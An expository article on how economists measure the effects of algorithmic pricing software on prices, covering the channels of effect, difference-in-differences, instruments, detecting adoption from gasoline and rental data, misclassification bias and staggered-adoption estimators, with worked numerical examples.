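# Measuring how pricing algorithms change prices and wages across an economy

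## Defining the price effect and the comparison that measures it

Algorithmic pricing uses software to set or recommend prices based on data about demand, costs or rivals. Airlines adopted it early, followed by online retailers, hotels, gasoline stations and landlords. Some employers use similar software to set pay. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports a Bank of England survey of more than 1,600 firms over the three months to January 2026, in which 21% used algorithms to adjust prices in response to demand, capacity or competitors' prices. Firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year.

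To measure how pricing software affects prices, economists mostly compare firms that use it (adopters) with firms that do not (non-adopters), before and after adoption. The calculation is simple, and the main difficulties are deciding whose prices to measure and judging what adopters would have charged without the software.

### What the software does

The simplest products follow a fixed rule that the seller picks in advance, such as matching the cheapest rival's price or staying a dollar below it. Repricer.com, a service for sellers on Amazon, eBay and similar marketplaces, advertised in March 2021 that it could react to a competitor's price change within 90 seconds. That speed cost $249 a month, while hourly repricing cost $79, as the economists MacKay and Brown noted in a letter to Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Two programs that undercut each other will drive prices down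 until something stops them, so sellers often add a reset. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants design such rules. The instructions suggest jumping back to the maximum price whenever one's own price would fall too low.

Revenue-management tools recommend a price and leave the decision to a person. YieldStar, from the American property-software company RealPage, forecasts supply and demand, estimates how sensitive renters are to price, and recommends a rent for the property manager to accept or review. Managers reportedly accept the recommended rent 80 to 90% of the time, according to *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026).

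*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes the kind of learning algorithm that reached German gasoline stations around 2017. The program trains on past prices, sales, costs and market conditions. It then sets a price, adds the resulting sales to its data and repeats the process. Many of these programs use reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely if it produced good results before. Developers say most customers let the software run without human intervention, but they disclose little about how it works.

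Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* defines pricing algorithms as programs that adjust prices autonomously, which would leave out YieldStar. A wider definition that includes recommendations is better for measurement, since a recommendation that managers nearly always accept moves rents much as an automatic change would. But human involvement can also weaken the effect. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Under one version of the rules, prices started higher than under the others, then declined as people overrode the algorithm or undercut its prices.

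### Whose price, and which feature of it

Brookings considers two online shops that sell the same item at a competitive price of $15, one of which installs a program that always undercuts the other by $3. The other shop can no longer win customers by cutting its price, because the program immediately lowers the adopter's price too. It does better to raise its price, and prices might settle at $20 and $17. The adopter's price has then risen by $2 and its rival's by $5. The market average has risen by $3.50 if the two shops sell equal amounts, and by less if the cheaper shop sells more. Someone who compared only the two final prices would see that the adopter charges less and wrongly conclude that the algorithm lowers prices.

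*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) reports price gaps among five large American online sellers of allergy medicine. The retailer with the fastest software had the lowest prices. One that repriced daily charged about 10% more for identical products, and two that repriced weekly charged about 30% more. Yet Brown and MacKay estimate, using a model of the market, that average prices are 5% higher than they would be if all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The gaps between retailers come from observed prices, but the 5% comes from a simulation, so its accuracy depends on the model.

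The effect on the economy's price level depends partly on the share of household spending that goes to products like these. If they made up 2% of spending, a 5% rise in their average price would directly add 0.1% to consumer prices. The full effect would also depend on where households moved their spending and how other sellers responded.

Software can also change how often prices move without changing how high they are. Lombardelli and Patel report that about 15% of British hotel prices changed from one month to the next in 2005, and that roughly 80% do now. Over the same two decades, hotel prices rose broadly in line with those of services whose prices change far less often. This is evidence against the idea that constant repricing must make prices rise steadily. But each sector has its own history of costs and demand, so the comparison could easily miss an effect of a few per cent in either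 direction.

In *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks*, Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy review the research and reach a similar position. They expect cost changes to reach prices faster and prices to vary more between buyers, but they find the effect on the level of prices ambiguous. Even a clear rise in the level would differ from lasting inflation. If software raises a market's prices by 5% in one year and has no further effect, it adds to that market's inflation only in that year.

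### Five ways software can move prices

Economists cannot tell why a price rose from the price alone, so they also look at the quantity sold. The main explanations imply different combinations of changes in price and quantity.

*Responsive pricing* means adjusting prices faster when demand or cost changes. In Calder-Wang and Kim's account, a landlord without software is slow to notice a recession, keeps asking last year's rent and ends up with empty apartments. A landlord with the software cuts the rent sooner and fills the building. When demand recovers, the landlord with the software raises rents promptly and accepts some vacancies, while the other has a full building but charges too little.

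*Reaction to rivals* produces the $20 and $17. Each firm pursues its own profit without colluding. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay use a model to show that one fast algorithm can raise prices above the competitive level on its own, even against a rival too short-sighted to sustain collusion.

*Coordinated pricing* means prices that maximise the joint profit of several sellers, whether or not they agreed to it. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses some tenants to the building across the street. If both buildings use the same software, and it sets rents to maximise their combined profit, tenants who move across the street still add to that profit, so the best rent is higher. Adopters then charge more and have more vacancies, whether demand is strong or weak. The effect grows with penetration, the share of a market's units or sellers that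 use the software. Under responsive pricing, adopters' rents and occupancy should move in the same direction as penetration increases, either both up or both down.

*Charging buyers differently* raises some prices and lowers others. Aparicio, Metzman and Rigobon (2021), in *The Pricing Strategies of Online Grocery Retailers*, found algorithms that set different prices by delivery ZIP code. The average price can rise or fall, and sales may grow if lower prices bring in people who could not otherwise afford the product.

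*Lower costs* should bring prices down and sales up. Better forecasts, for example, can reduce food waste and idle stock. Algorithms may also reduce advertising costs. Sellers on Amazon bid for visibility in search results, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes these bids as a cost that feeds into prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman argue that algorithms may keep bids low as well as keep prices high. Across nearly 2,400 product searches, heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices where shoppers compared few options and higher prices where comparing was easy. This correlation fits their model, but other differences between the markets could also produce it.

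| Channel | Price, compared with no software | Quantity sold, compared with no software |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive pricing, weak demand | Adopter's price lower | Adopter sells more |
| Responsive pricing, strong demand | Adopter's price higher | Adopter sells less |
| Reaction to rivals | Higher for adopter and rivals, with the adopter cheaper | Market total lower, adopter's share larger |
| Coordinated pricing | Adopters' prices higher | Adopters sell less |
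| Charging buyers differently | Higher for some, lower for others | Uncertain, higher if new buyers enter |
| Lower costs | Lower | Higher |

Some of these rows are hard to distinguish in practice. During a boom, responsive and coordinated pricing both predict higher rents and emptier buildings. During a slump, responsive pricing can look like lower costs. Many studies also report the margin, which is price minus some measure of cost, and margins can rise while prices fall. If a shop's unit cost falls from 80 to 75 and its price falls from 100 to 98, its margin rises from 20 to 23.

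### The two-by-two comparison

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular quasi-experimental method, meaning a method that looks for something close to an experiment in events that nobody randomised. The basic version needs two groups and two periods. Here the numbers are average prices:

| | Before | After | Change |
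|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 100 | 106 | 6 |
| Non-adopters | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | **2** |

Adopters' prices rose by 6, but non-adopters' prices also rose by 4, perhaps because wholesale costs went up for everyone. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an estimated software effect of 2. Comparing only adopters' prices before and after adoption would have given an estimate of 6.

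The calculation relies on a number that nobody can observe: the price adopters would have charged in the second period had they not adopted. Write *Y*₁(0) and *Y*₂(0) for a firm's price without the software in each period, and E for an average. The parallel trends assumption, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) state it in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, is

E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | adopters] = E[*Y*₂(0) − *Y*₁(0) | non-adopters].

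The right-hand side is the 4 in the table. Adding it to the adopters' starting price of 100 gives a missing price of 104, so the effect is 106 minus 104, or 2. This is the average effect on the firms that adopted. The effect might have been different for firms that did not adopt, possibly for the same reason they chose not to.

Parallel trends allows the groups to have different price levels. The apartment buildings that adopted pricing software, for instance, tend to be newer and taller, with more amenities. If adopters in the table had started at 110 and ended at 116, the estimate would still be 2, though comparing prices only after adoption would have given 12. The assumption fails if the two groups' prices would have changed by different amounts without the software. Suppose adopters' prices were already rising by 6 a period, because the landlords who bought software were in fast-improving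 districts, while non-adopters' prices rose by 4. Adopters' prices would then have reached the table's 106 without the software, so the true effect is zero, but the estimate is still 2. The estimate can also be too low. If struggling firms are the ones that adopt, and their prices would otherwise have risen only to 102, the true effect is 4, twice the estimate.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the unit of measurement. If rents of $1,000 and $2,000 both rise by 4%, their trends are parallel in percentages but not in dollars, since one rises by $40 and the other by $80. For this reason, researchers often use the logarithm of price, which assumes that prices in both groups would have grown by the same percentage without the algorithm.

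Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. Roth and colleagues explain that passing this test is weak reassurance, because such tests often lack the statistical power to detect a difference in trend large enough to matter, and reporting only the studies that pass can itself distort the results. Even groups that matched perfectly in the past could diverge after adoption for other reasons, and Calder-Wang and Kim call the assumption "inherently untestable". Researchers can, however, calculate how large a departure from the assumption would overturn the finding. If the two groups' price changes never differed by more than 1 in any earlier period, and the departure after adoption was no larger, the effect in the example lies between 1 and 3, before allowing for sampling error.

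The method also requires that adoption not affect prices before it happens, which could fail if a landlord starts testing higher rents before the installation date. Nor can adoption affect non-adopters' prices. In the two-shop example, the method would give 2 minus 5, or −3, even though both prices had risen. Such spillovers require a different comparison group, as does staggered adoption, in which firms adopt at different dates.

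### Instruments

Firms choose whether to adopt pricing software, and their reasons may also affect their prices. A gasoline station may buy the software because it has a capable new manager or because a nearby competitor is about to close. If such changes happen at about the time of adoption, no amount of data on earlier prices will separate their effect from the software's.

An instrument is a variable that shifts adoption but affects the outcome in no other way. It isolates the part of adoption that is unrelated to the manager or the competitor. For German gasoline, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used adoption by the brand's headquarters, reasoning that a brand may subsidise software for its stations regardless of conditions at any one of them. They could not observe the headquarters' decision, so they used the share of the brand's stations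 that had adopted instead. With this instrument, they estimate that margins rose by about 15%. In an earlier draft (2021), they also used the quality of local broadband, which cloud-based software needs. For apartments, Calder-Wang and Kim used how common the software was in the other cities where a building's management company operates.

Each of these instruments is valid only if the "in no other way" condition holds. If a brand that promoted pricing software also changed its discount policy that year, the brand instrument would pick up the effects of both. Researchers can seldom confirm the condition from data alone. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) describes the validity of an instrument as difficult to test, and for some kinds of instrument impossible. The case for an instrument therefore rests largely on knowledge of the industry, such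 as who pays for the software and what else headquarters decides.

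## Finding out which firms adopted the software and when

To compare firms that adopted pricing software with firms that didn't, researchers need to know which firms adopted it and when, but in most industries nobody publishes this information. In *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) give this lack of data as a key reason economists had theories about pricing software but no evidence on its effects.

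In the German gasoline market, outsiders can learn little about which stations use pricing software. Fuel retailers keep quiet about their pricing technology, and vendors about their customers, so Clark, Ershov and their co-authors could not determine any vendor's market share. In December 2017 the trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that software from a2i Systems, a Danish company, had been on sale to German stations since that summer. But a2i later told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

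Even a public contract between a vendor and a gasoline brand would not show which stations used the software, because station owners often pay much of the cost of new equipment. When Mobil launched contactless payment in the 1990s, owners had to install pumps costing up to $17,000 each, with a $1,000 rebate. In Canada, fewer than half of the leading brands' stations had electronic payment ten years after it first appeared.

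### Inferring adoption from pricing behaviour

The researchers did have a price history for every German station, accurate to within minutes. They reasoned that adopting the software should change how a station reprices, so they chose several measures of repricing, which they call markers, to detect adoption. In their July 2020 draft, Clark, Ershov and their co-authors used the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change, and the time a station took to respond to a rival's change.

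To date the shift they used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which economists apply when they suspect a change but do not know when it happened. The researchers ran it separately for each station and each marker:

1. Average the marker by week from 2016 to 2018.
2. Pick a candidate week *w* and estimate *y*ₜ = *a* + *b*·*D*ₜ(*w*) + *c*·*oil*ₜ + *e*ₜ. Here *y*ₜ is the marker in week *t*, *D*ₜ(*w*) is 0 before week *w* and 1 from then on, *oil*ₜ is the price of crude and *e*ₜ is whatever remains unexplained. The coefficient *b* is the size of the jump at *w*. Including the oil price helps to keep a swing in crude from passing for a change in the station's habits.
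3. Calculate the F-statistic for the hypothesis that *b* is zero. It is large if a jump at *w* explains much of the marker's movement.
4. Repeat for every week in the middle 70% of the period, about 110 weeks. Nearer the ends, there is too little data on one side of the candidate week.
5. Keep the week with the highest F-statistic as the best candidate for a break.
6. Count the break as significant at the 5% level if that F-statistic is at least 8.68.

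The critical value for an ordinary F-test of one coefficient is about 3.8. It is higher here because the largest of 110 F-statistics will often exceed 3.8 by chance.

A station might change its price six times a day until June 2017 and ten times a day afterwards (six and ten are the averages in the July 2020 draft). If the candidate week is in January 2017, the "after" period includes months when the station still made six changes a day, so the jump fits the data badly. The fit improves as the candidate week approaches June, where the F-statistic peaks.

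A significant break in one marker turned out to mean very little, because nearly every station had one. Of 13,426 stations, 12,402 broke in the number of price changes. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers broke close together, and dated adoption to the midpoint between the breaks. They changed the details from version to version, as the January 2021 draft and Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary show:

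| Version | Markers | Rule | Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Number of price changes, average size of change, response time to rivals | Two of three within eight weeks | 4,441 stations, about 30% |
| January 2021 | The same three | Two of three within four weeks | 3,323 stations |
| 2023 | Number of price changes, response time to rivals, response to crude oil shocks, response to local weather | Two of four within four weeks | About 20% of stations |

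The share of stations counted as adopters therefore depends a good deal on the rule, and some may be counted only because their breaks happened to fall close together. Two dates picked at random from 110 weeks fall within eight weeks of each other about 15% of the time. In the July 2020 draft, 5,449 stations had a significant break in response time. Within eight weeks of that break, 812 of them (15%) also had a break in the average size of their price changes, about what chance would produce, and 1,062 (19%) had a break in the number of price changes.

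Breaks in the number and the size of price changes coincided more often, at 3,104 stations. But these two markers are arithmetically linked. A station that needs to move its price by 12 cents in a day can take three steps of 4 cents or four steps of 3 cents, so anything that makes it reprice more often may also shrink the steps. The size marker was also inconsistent across drafts. After a break, the average change fell from 4.1 to 3.7 cents in the July 2020 draft, which used prices of E10 fuel, but rose from 2.7 to 2.9 cents in the January 2021 draft, which used E5. Replacing the size marker with responses to oil and weather was an improvement, but four markers form six possible pairs instead of three, which undoes some of the strictness gained from the shorter window.

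The timing of the breaks is the best evidence that the method detects something real. Over half of the significant breaks in the number of price changes came in the spring and summer of 2017, when the trade press said the software was arriving. If the dates were random, about a quarter would have fallen in that period. The clustering suggests that many stations changed how they set prices at that time, but it cannot show that any particular station bought software.

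Other changes in pricing policy can trigger the rule. The July 2020 draft found a group of stations that had structural breaks in both response time and the size of price changes in mid-2016, a year too early. About 45% of them belonged to Aral and Shell, and the researchers suspected that lingering effects of a price-matching guarantee Shell had introduced in 2015 were the cause.

A station might also look like an adopter because its neighbour is one. If the station across the road starts changing its price ten times a day, a manager who matches it by hand will reprice more often and respond faster. Clark, Ershov and their co-authors argue that this cannot be common, because in many ZIP codes with two stations only one showed a break in its pricing. Of just over 1,300 such ZIP codes in the July 2020 draft, about 700 had no adopter and 450 had one. In about 120, one station adopted and the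 other followed, and in about 40 both adopted in the same month. The 450 ZIP codes with one adopter show that imitation is not automatic. But any imitators would be among the 160 or so with two adopters, which the study needs to measure what happens when both stations use software. The researchers got similar results after dropping the 40 where both adopted in the same month, but this does not address the case of a manager who took a few months to start copying.

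The method also misclassifies some adopters as non-adopters, because a station that installed software before 2016 may show no break. Difference-in-differences compares changes, so a constant effect at such a station would not bias the estimate. But an effect that was still growing would raise prices in the comparison group and make the estimated effect on later adopters too small.

### Piecing adoption together from public traces

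In American rental housing, software vendors readily advertised their customers. Calder-Wang and Kim started with an industry conference that surveyed its participants from 2008 to 2011 and listed online the management companies and owners that used pricing software. Internet archives hold old versions of that page. The researchers added customer announcements from RealPage and from Rainmaker, the company behind a rival product called Lease Rent Options (LRO), and searched by hand for press releases and social media posts. They matched the companies to buildings in a commercial database of rents and occupancy. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings and 34% of the apartments in the database had adopted the software.

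These records show which product a company bought and when. The German researchers could not tell whether two neighbouring stations used the same program, which matters a great deal for any claim about coordination.

A company that never announced its purchase would be missing, so Calder-Wang and Kim compared their total with RealPage's own disclosures. RealPage said in 2024 that YieldStar and a newer product, AI Revenue Management, priced 6.7% of all rental homes in American metropolitan areas and that LRO, which it had bought in 2017, priced another 3.7%. Calder-Wang and Kim applied these shares to the 50 metropolitan areas in their data, adjusted for growth since 2019, and arrived at about 2.55 million apartments. They had found 2.42 million. (The growth adjustment they print actually works out at 2.45 million, which is closer still.)

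The match is better evidence for the total than for individual buildings, since wrongly included buildings can offset missing ones. It may also be too close, because RealPage's shares refer to all rental homes in those areas, while the database covers about 80% of apartments in large buildings. If RealPage's customers were spread evenly across large buildings, the researchers should have found closer to 2 million. Its customers may be concentrated in the professionally managed buildings that the database covers best, or the panel may include some buildings that did not use the software.

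One source of such errors is that the database lists only the company that managed each building in 2019, so Calder-Wang and Kim had to apply that name to every earlier year. Suppose a family firm ran a building until 2015 and then handed it to a national company that had used the software since 2009. The panel would show the building as an adopter from 2009, six years too early. Because the industry was consolidating, Calder-Wang and Kim expect the panel to contain too many adopters in the early years. The opposite error is also possible if a building left a company that used the software for one that did not.

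Another assumption is that a company never stops using the software once it has started. RealPage reported renewal rates of about 96.5% a year, so this is reasonable over short periods. But at that rate, 84% of customers would remain after five years and only 70% after ten.

This approach suits an industry with a few large vendors that seek publicity. To cover the whole economy, economists have used job advertisements instead.

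### Prices that move together

Some studies of online sellers look for prices that follow a rival's. Chen and colleagues (2016) searched Amazon for sellers whose prices tracked a target, such as the lowest price for the same product. Zhao and Berman use the same idea in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* to build an index of algorithm use for whole product categories, from data on about 2 million products.

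Prices can move together without any software. Say that two shops sell the same humidifier, and each charges the wholesale cost plus an amount of its own: *p*₁ = *c* + *u*₁ and *p*₂ = *c* + *u*₂. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ vary equally and are unrelated to each other and to the cost, the correlation between the two prices is

Var(*c*) / [Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)].

If changes in a shared wholesale cost account for 80% of the variance of each of two shops' prices, the correlation between those prices is 0.8, even if neither shop has looked at the other's price. Seasonal demand can have the same effect. A category with volatile costs may therefore score high on an index based on price correlation even though its sellers set prices by hand.

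Researchers could subtract the seller's costs, as the German study tries to do with crude oil prices, but they seldom know what an online seller pays for its goods. The timing of price changes is more promising. A wholesaler's price increase reaches both shops at about the same time, whereas a matching program makes one shop repeatedly follow the other within minutes.

Even a perfect version of this measure would miss some pricing software. RealPage says its recommendations depend much more on a building's own supply and demand than on competitors' rents, so its customers' prices need not track any particular rival's. Researchers also cannot tell from an index for a whole category which sellers adopted the software or when, so they cannot use it to compare adopters before and after adoption.

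### What wrong labels do to the estimate

Denteh and Kédagni (2022), in *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models*, work out how mistakes in the list of adopters affect a difference-in-differences estimate. In the simplest case the mistakes are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with prices or with how much the software changes them. Then

estimate = true effect × (1 − share of listed adopters that did not adopt − share of listed non-adopters that did).

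Suppose the software raises margins by 1.5 cents a litre. If 20% of the listed adopters never adopted it, the average increase in that group is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 cents. If 10% of the listed non-adopters did adopt it, the average increase in their group is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 cents. The estimated effect is the difference between the two groups, 1.05 cents, which is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 of the true effect.

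A researcher who does not know the two error rates can still put a limit on their sum. If the sum is at most 0.3, an estimate of 1.05 cents means the true effect is between 1.05 and 1.5 cents. If the sum could be as high as 0.5, the upper end rises to 2.1 cents.

Random mistakes in identifying adopters shrink a simple comparison towards zero, but they make an estimate that uses an instrument too large. Negi and Negi (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment*, note that instruments give biased results when the mismeasured variable is a yes or no. If support from headquarters raises the true share of adopters by 50 percentage points, and so raises average margins by 0.75 cents, the true effect of adoption is 1.5 cents. A method that misses 20% of true adopters and wrongly flags 10% of true non-adopters would measure a rise of only 35 points. The instrument estimate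 divides the change in margins by the measured change in adoption, so it would be 0.75 / 0.35, or about 2.1 cents. Clark and Ershov and their co-authors argue that missing some adopters biases their results towards zero, but their main estimates use the brand instrument, so random mistakes would make the effect look too large.

When researchers infer adoption from prices, the mistakes are also probably not random, because whatever makes a station look like an adopter may change its margins too. If a discount station opens nearby, a manager will reprice more often, respond faster and earn less per litre. A new manager at a badly run station may speed up repricing and raise margins. The test could flag both stations although neither bought software. Negi and Negi show that such errors can violate the parallel trends assumption for the listed groups even when it holds for true adopters and non-adopters.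 In the example above, suppose that margins at the 20% of wrongly listed adopters rose by 3 cents for some other reason. The estimate would rise by 0.6, from 1.05 to 1.65, which is more than the true effect. If their margins fell by 3 cents, the estimate would be 0.45.

Whether the test detects an adopter may also depend on what the software does. Suppose the software raises margins by 3 cents at half of the adopting stations and changes their repricing so much that the test detects all of them. The other half gain nothing, reprice as before and go undetected. The estimated effect is then 3 cents, but the true average is 1.5. The estimate can also be too low if the software's most profitable strategy is to hold a high, steady price, which produces no burst of price changes. Suppose the test detects the half of adopters that gain 0.5 cents and misses the half that gain 2.5. If the missed stations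 make up a quarter of the listed non-adopters, the estimate is 0.5 − 0.25 × 2.5, or about −0.1 cents, although the true average is again 1.5.

Denteh and Kédagni found the same reversal in simulations where the true effect was 3 and they mislabelled the units with the largest effects. The estimate was 2.1 when they mislabelled 5% of each group, 0.2 at 20%, and −0.8 at 30%. Real errors may follow a less harmful pattern, but the simulations show that even moderate error rates can badly bias the estimate.

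The estimate kept the right sign when the only mistakes were false adopters. This gives some support to Calder-Wang and Kim's argument that using the 2019 management companies for earlier years makes the estimated differences between adopters and non-adopters too small. The argument still requires that rents in the wrongly listed buildings would have followed the same path as rents in the rest. That could fail if, for example, a building that a national company took over in 2015 was in a district where rents were already climbing.

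Even an imperfect second source of adoption data would help. Denteh and Kédagni show how to bound the true effect by combining two sources with different error rates, provided that the choice of source is unrelated to prices and to actual adoption. A vendor's customer list covering a few hundred German gasoline stations would show how often the break test is right. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that gasoline stations use.

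## Choosing the comparison when adoption is staggered and rivals react

Researchers with an accurate list of adopters still have to decide which firms' prices to compare with the adopters' prices. Firms adopt at different dates, so one that serves as a control this year may have the software next year. Firms also compete, so one firm's software can change the prices of rivals that have none. Either problem can make software that raises prices appear to lower them.

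### How the usual regression goes wrong

For years, economists handled staggered adoption with a two-way fixed effects regression, which has one constant per firm and one per period:

*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *β*·*D*ᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ.

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is firm *i*'s price in period *t*. The constant *α*ᵢ absorbs lasting differences between firms, and *λ*ₜ absorbs anything that moves all prices together, such as the cost of crude. *D*ᵢₜ is 1 once the firm has the software and 0 before, so *β* should be the software's effect. In *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018) surveyed the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 and found that about a fifth used this kind of regression.

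With two periods and one adoption date, *β* equals the two-by-two difference-in-differences. When dates are staggered, *β* is a weighted average of all the two-by-two comparisons in the data, as Goodman-Bacon (2021) shows in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*. Some of these comparisons use firms that already have the software as controls for firms that are just getting it.

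An example from De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille shows how much damage this can do. In a version with their numbers, two equally large groups of gasoline stations adopt the software, one in period 2 and the other in period 3. The software raises a station's price by 1 cent in its first period of use and by 4 cents in its second. Without it, every price would have stayed at 100 cents.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
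|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 100 | 101 | 104 |
| Late adopters | 100 | 100 | 101 |

The effects are 1 and 4 cents for the early adopters and 1 cent for the late adopters, so the true average is 2 cents. The regression averages two comparisons:

- From period 1 to period 2, early adopters' prices rise by 1 and late adopters' by 0. The difference is 1, which is correct.
- From period 2 to period 3, late adopters' prices rise by 1. The early adopters now serve as the control group, and their prices rise by 3. The difference is −2.

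The average of 1 and −2 is −0.5, so the regression implies that the software cuts prices by half a cent, although it raised the price at every station that used it. Parallel trends holds exactly in this example and there is no sampling error, so a larger sample would not correct the estimate.

The same result in terms of weights is

*β* = 1 × (early, period 2) + ½ × (late, period 3) − ½ × (early, period 3),

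or 1 + ½ − 2. The negative weight arises because the regression, in effect, first predicts who has the software from the firm and period constants. Early adopters have it in two-thirds of periods, all stations have it in period 3, and the overall average is one half. The prediction for early adopters in period 3 is therefore 2/3 + 1 − 1/2, or 7/6. Their actual value of 1 is lower, so the regression counts them as having less software than expected and subtracts their outcome.

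If the effect were always 1 cent, the regression's weighted average would still be 1 cent. Differences in the effect between groups distort the estimate less than changes over time do. If the effect stays at 1 cent for early adopters and 4 cents for late adopters, the regression gives 2.5 cents, while the true average is 2 cents. To interpret *β* as a causal effect, Goodman-Bacon therefore requires parallel trends and effects that do not change over time.

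The second condition is implausible for pricing software, because a learning program may improve as it collects data and managers may come to trust its recommendations. In the rental market, Calder-Wang and Kim find that the software's effect changed sign between the 2008 to 2010 recession and the later recovery.

Firms that never adopt reduce the problem. If the example had a third group of the same size that never adopted, the weight on the early adopters' 4-cent effect would rise from −½ to zero, and the regression would give 1 cent. If 80% of stations never adopted, roughly the share in the German gasoline data, it would give about 1.6 cents, which is still too low but has the right sign. The regression therefore becomes less reliable as adoption spreads.

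De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille recommend checking the sign of *β* by scaling the weights to average 1, then dividing the absolute value of *β* by the weights' standard deviation. The result is the smallest standard deviation of the true effects at which their average could have the opposite sign from *β*. In the three-period example, this threshold is 0.27 cents, but the true effects of 1, 1 and 4 cents have a standard deviation of 1.4 cents, so the sign of *β* cannot be trusted.

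### Comparing each cohort with firms that have not adopted

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, begin by defining the effects they want to know. They group firms into cohorts by adoption date. For the cohort that adopted in period *g*, the average effect in period *t* is

ATT(*g*, *t*) = E[*Y*ₜ(1) − *Y*ₜ(0) | adopted in *g*],

where *Y*ₜ(1) and *Y*ₜ(0) are the prices with and without the software, and ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". If trends are parallel and firms do not react before they adopt, this equals

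E[*Y*ₜ − *Y*₍g₋₁₎ | adopted in *g*] − E[*Y*ₜ − *Y*₍g₋₁₎ | controls].

Each price change is measured from the last period before the cohort adopted the software. The controls are firms that never adopt or, in a variant, firms that have not adopted by period *t*, so a firm that already has the software is never a control.

For the early adopters in period 2, the formula gives (101 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 1, which is correct. In period 3 every station has the software, so no controls remain and the method gives no estimate. This is better than a wrong answer, but it leaves two of the three effects unknown. If a third group never adopted and kept its price at 100, the method would recover all three effects.

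The researcher then averages the effects with explicit weights. With cohorts of equal size, the example gives four possible averages:

| Method of averaging | Calculation | Result in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Every station and period with the software counts equally | (1 + 4 + 1) / 3 | 2 |
| Average each cohort over time, then average the cohorts | (2.5 + 1) / 2 | 1.75 |
| Average by time since adoption | (1 + 4) / 2 | 2.5 |
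| Average by calendar period | (1 + 2.5) / 2 | 1.75 |

All four are correct, but they measure different things. The software's current effect on adopters' prices is the average for period 3 alone, which is 2.5 cents. Calculating the software's contribution to a price index also requires weighting the cohorts by sales.

Averages by time since adoption can mislead because the mix of cohorts changes. Suppose the software adds 5 cents at early adopters in the first period after adoption and 4 cents in the second. At late adopters it adds 1 cent in the first period, and their second period is not in the data. The average effect seems to grow from 3 cents to 4, although it shrank in the only cohort observed for both periods. Callaway and Sant'Anna recommend using only cohorts observed for the full span, which here gives 5 cents followed by 4.

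Firms that never buy pricing software may be poor controls because they may be older, smaller or in decline, and their prices may follow a different path. Firms that adopt later are probably more like current adopters, but fewer of them remain as adoption spreads. Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopting apartment buildings with buildings in the same city and rent quartile that never adopted, adjusting for features such as age and amenities. Their results held when they added buildings that had not adopted yet. The results also held when they dropped the buildings that never adopted, but the evidence for later years was weaker, as one would expect with few future adopters left.

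Several other estimators also keep existing adopters out of the control group. In the imputation method of Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, researchers estimate the firm and period constants using only observations of firms not using the software. They use these constants to predict what each adopter would have charged without it, and subtract the prediction from the actual price. Roth and colleagues explain that this method differs from Callaway and Sant'Anna's mainly in its baseline, which is all the periods before adoption rather than only the last one.

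Suppose the software arrives in period 3, and that without it adopters' prices would have been 0, 1 and 2 cents above non-adopters' in periods 1, 2 and 3. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method subtracts the period 2 gap of 1 cent, so it overstates the software's effect by 1 cent. Imputation subtracts the average earlier gap of 0.5 cents and overstates the effect by 1.5 cents. If the underlying gap were instead always zero, but adopters' prices were 1 cent high in period 2 by chance, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method would understate the effect by 1 cent and imputation would understate it by 0.5 cents. Imputation therefore handles temporary noise better but does worse when the groups' prices are slowly drifting apart.

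Sun and Abraham's estimator compares adopters with firms that never adopt or, if there are none, with the last cohort to adopt. In a stacked regression, researchers build a separate dataset for each adoption date, with its own clean controls, and combine them. The regression determines how much weight each dataset's effect gets, so the average may not be the one the researcher wants. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's estimator also covers firms that drop the software, if past use has no lasting effect on prices. In Roth and colleagues' experience, these methods usually give similar answers.

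### How often the choice of estimator matters

*How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?* (Hull, 2026) used AI agents to re-estimate 1,430 regressions with staggered adoption from 116 economics papers. The estimate changed sign in 14.9% of comparisons with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and in 12.0% of comparisons with imputation. Some of these comparisons concern periods before adoption, when the true effect should be zero and the estimate's sign means little. Without them, the shares fall to 12.3% and 8.2%.

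Much of the remaining disagreement is noise. In the full sample, the two estimates had opposite signs and differed significantly in only 3 to 4% of comparisons. In the typical regression, negative weights made up 1.4% of the total absolute weight, compared with 25% in the three-period example. The newer methods are also less precise. Standard errors were on average 40% larger with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach and 9% larger with imputation.

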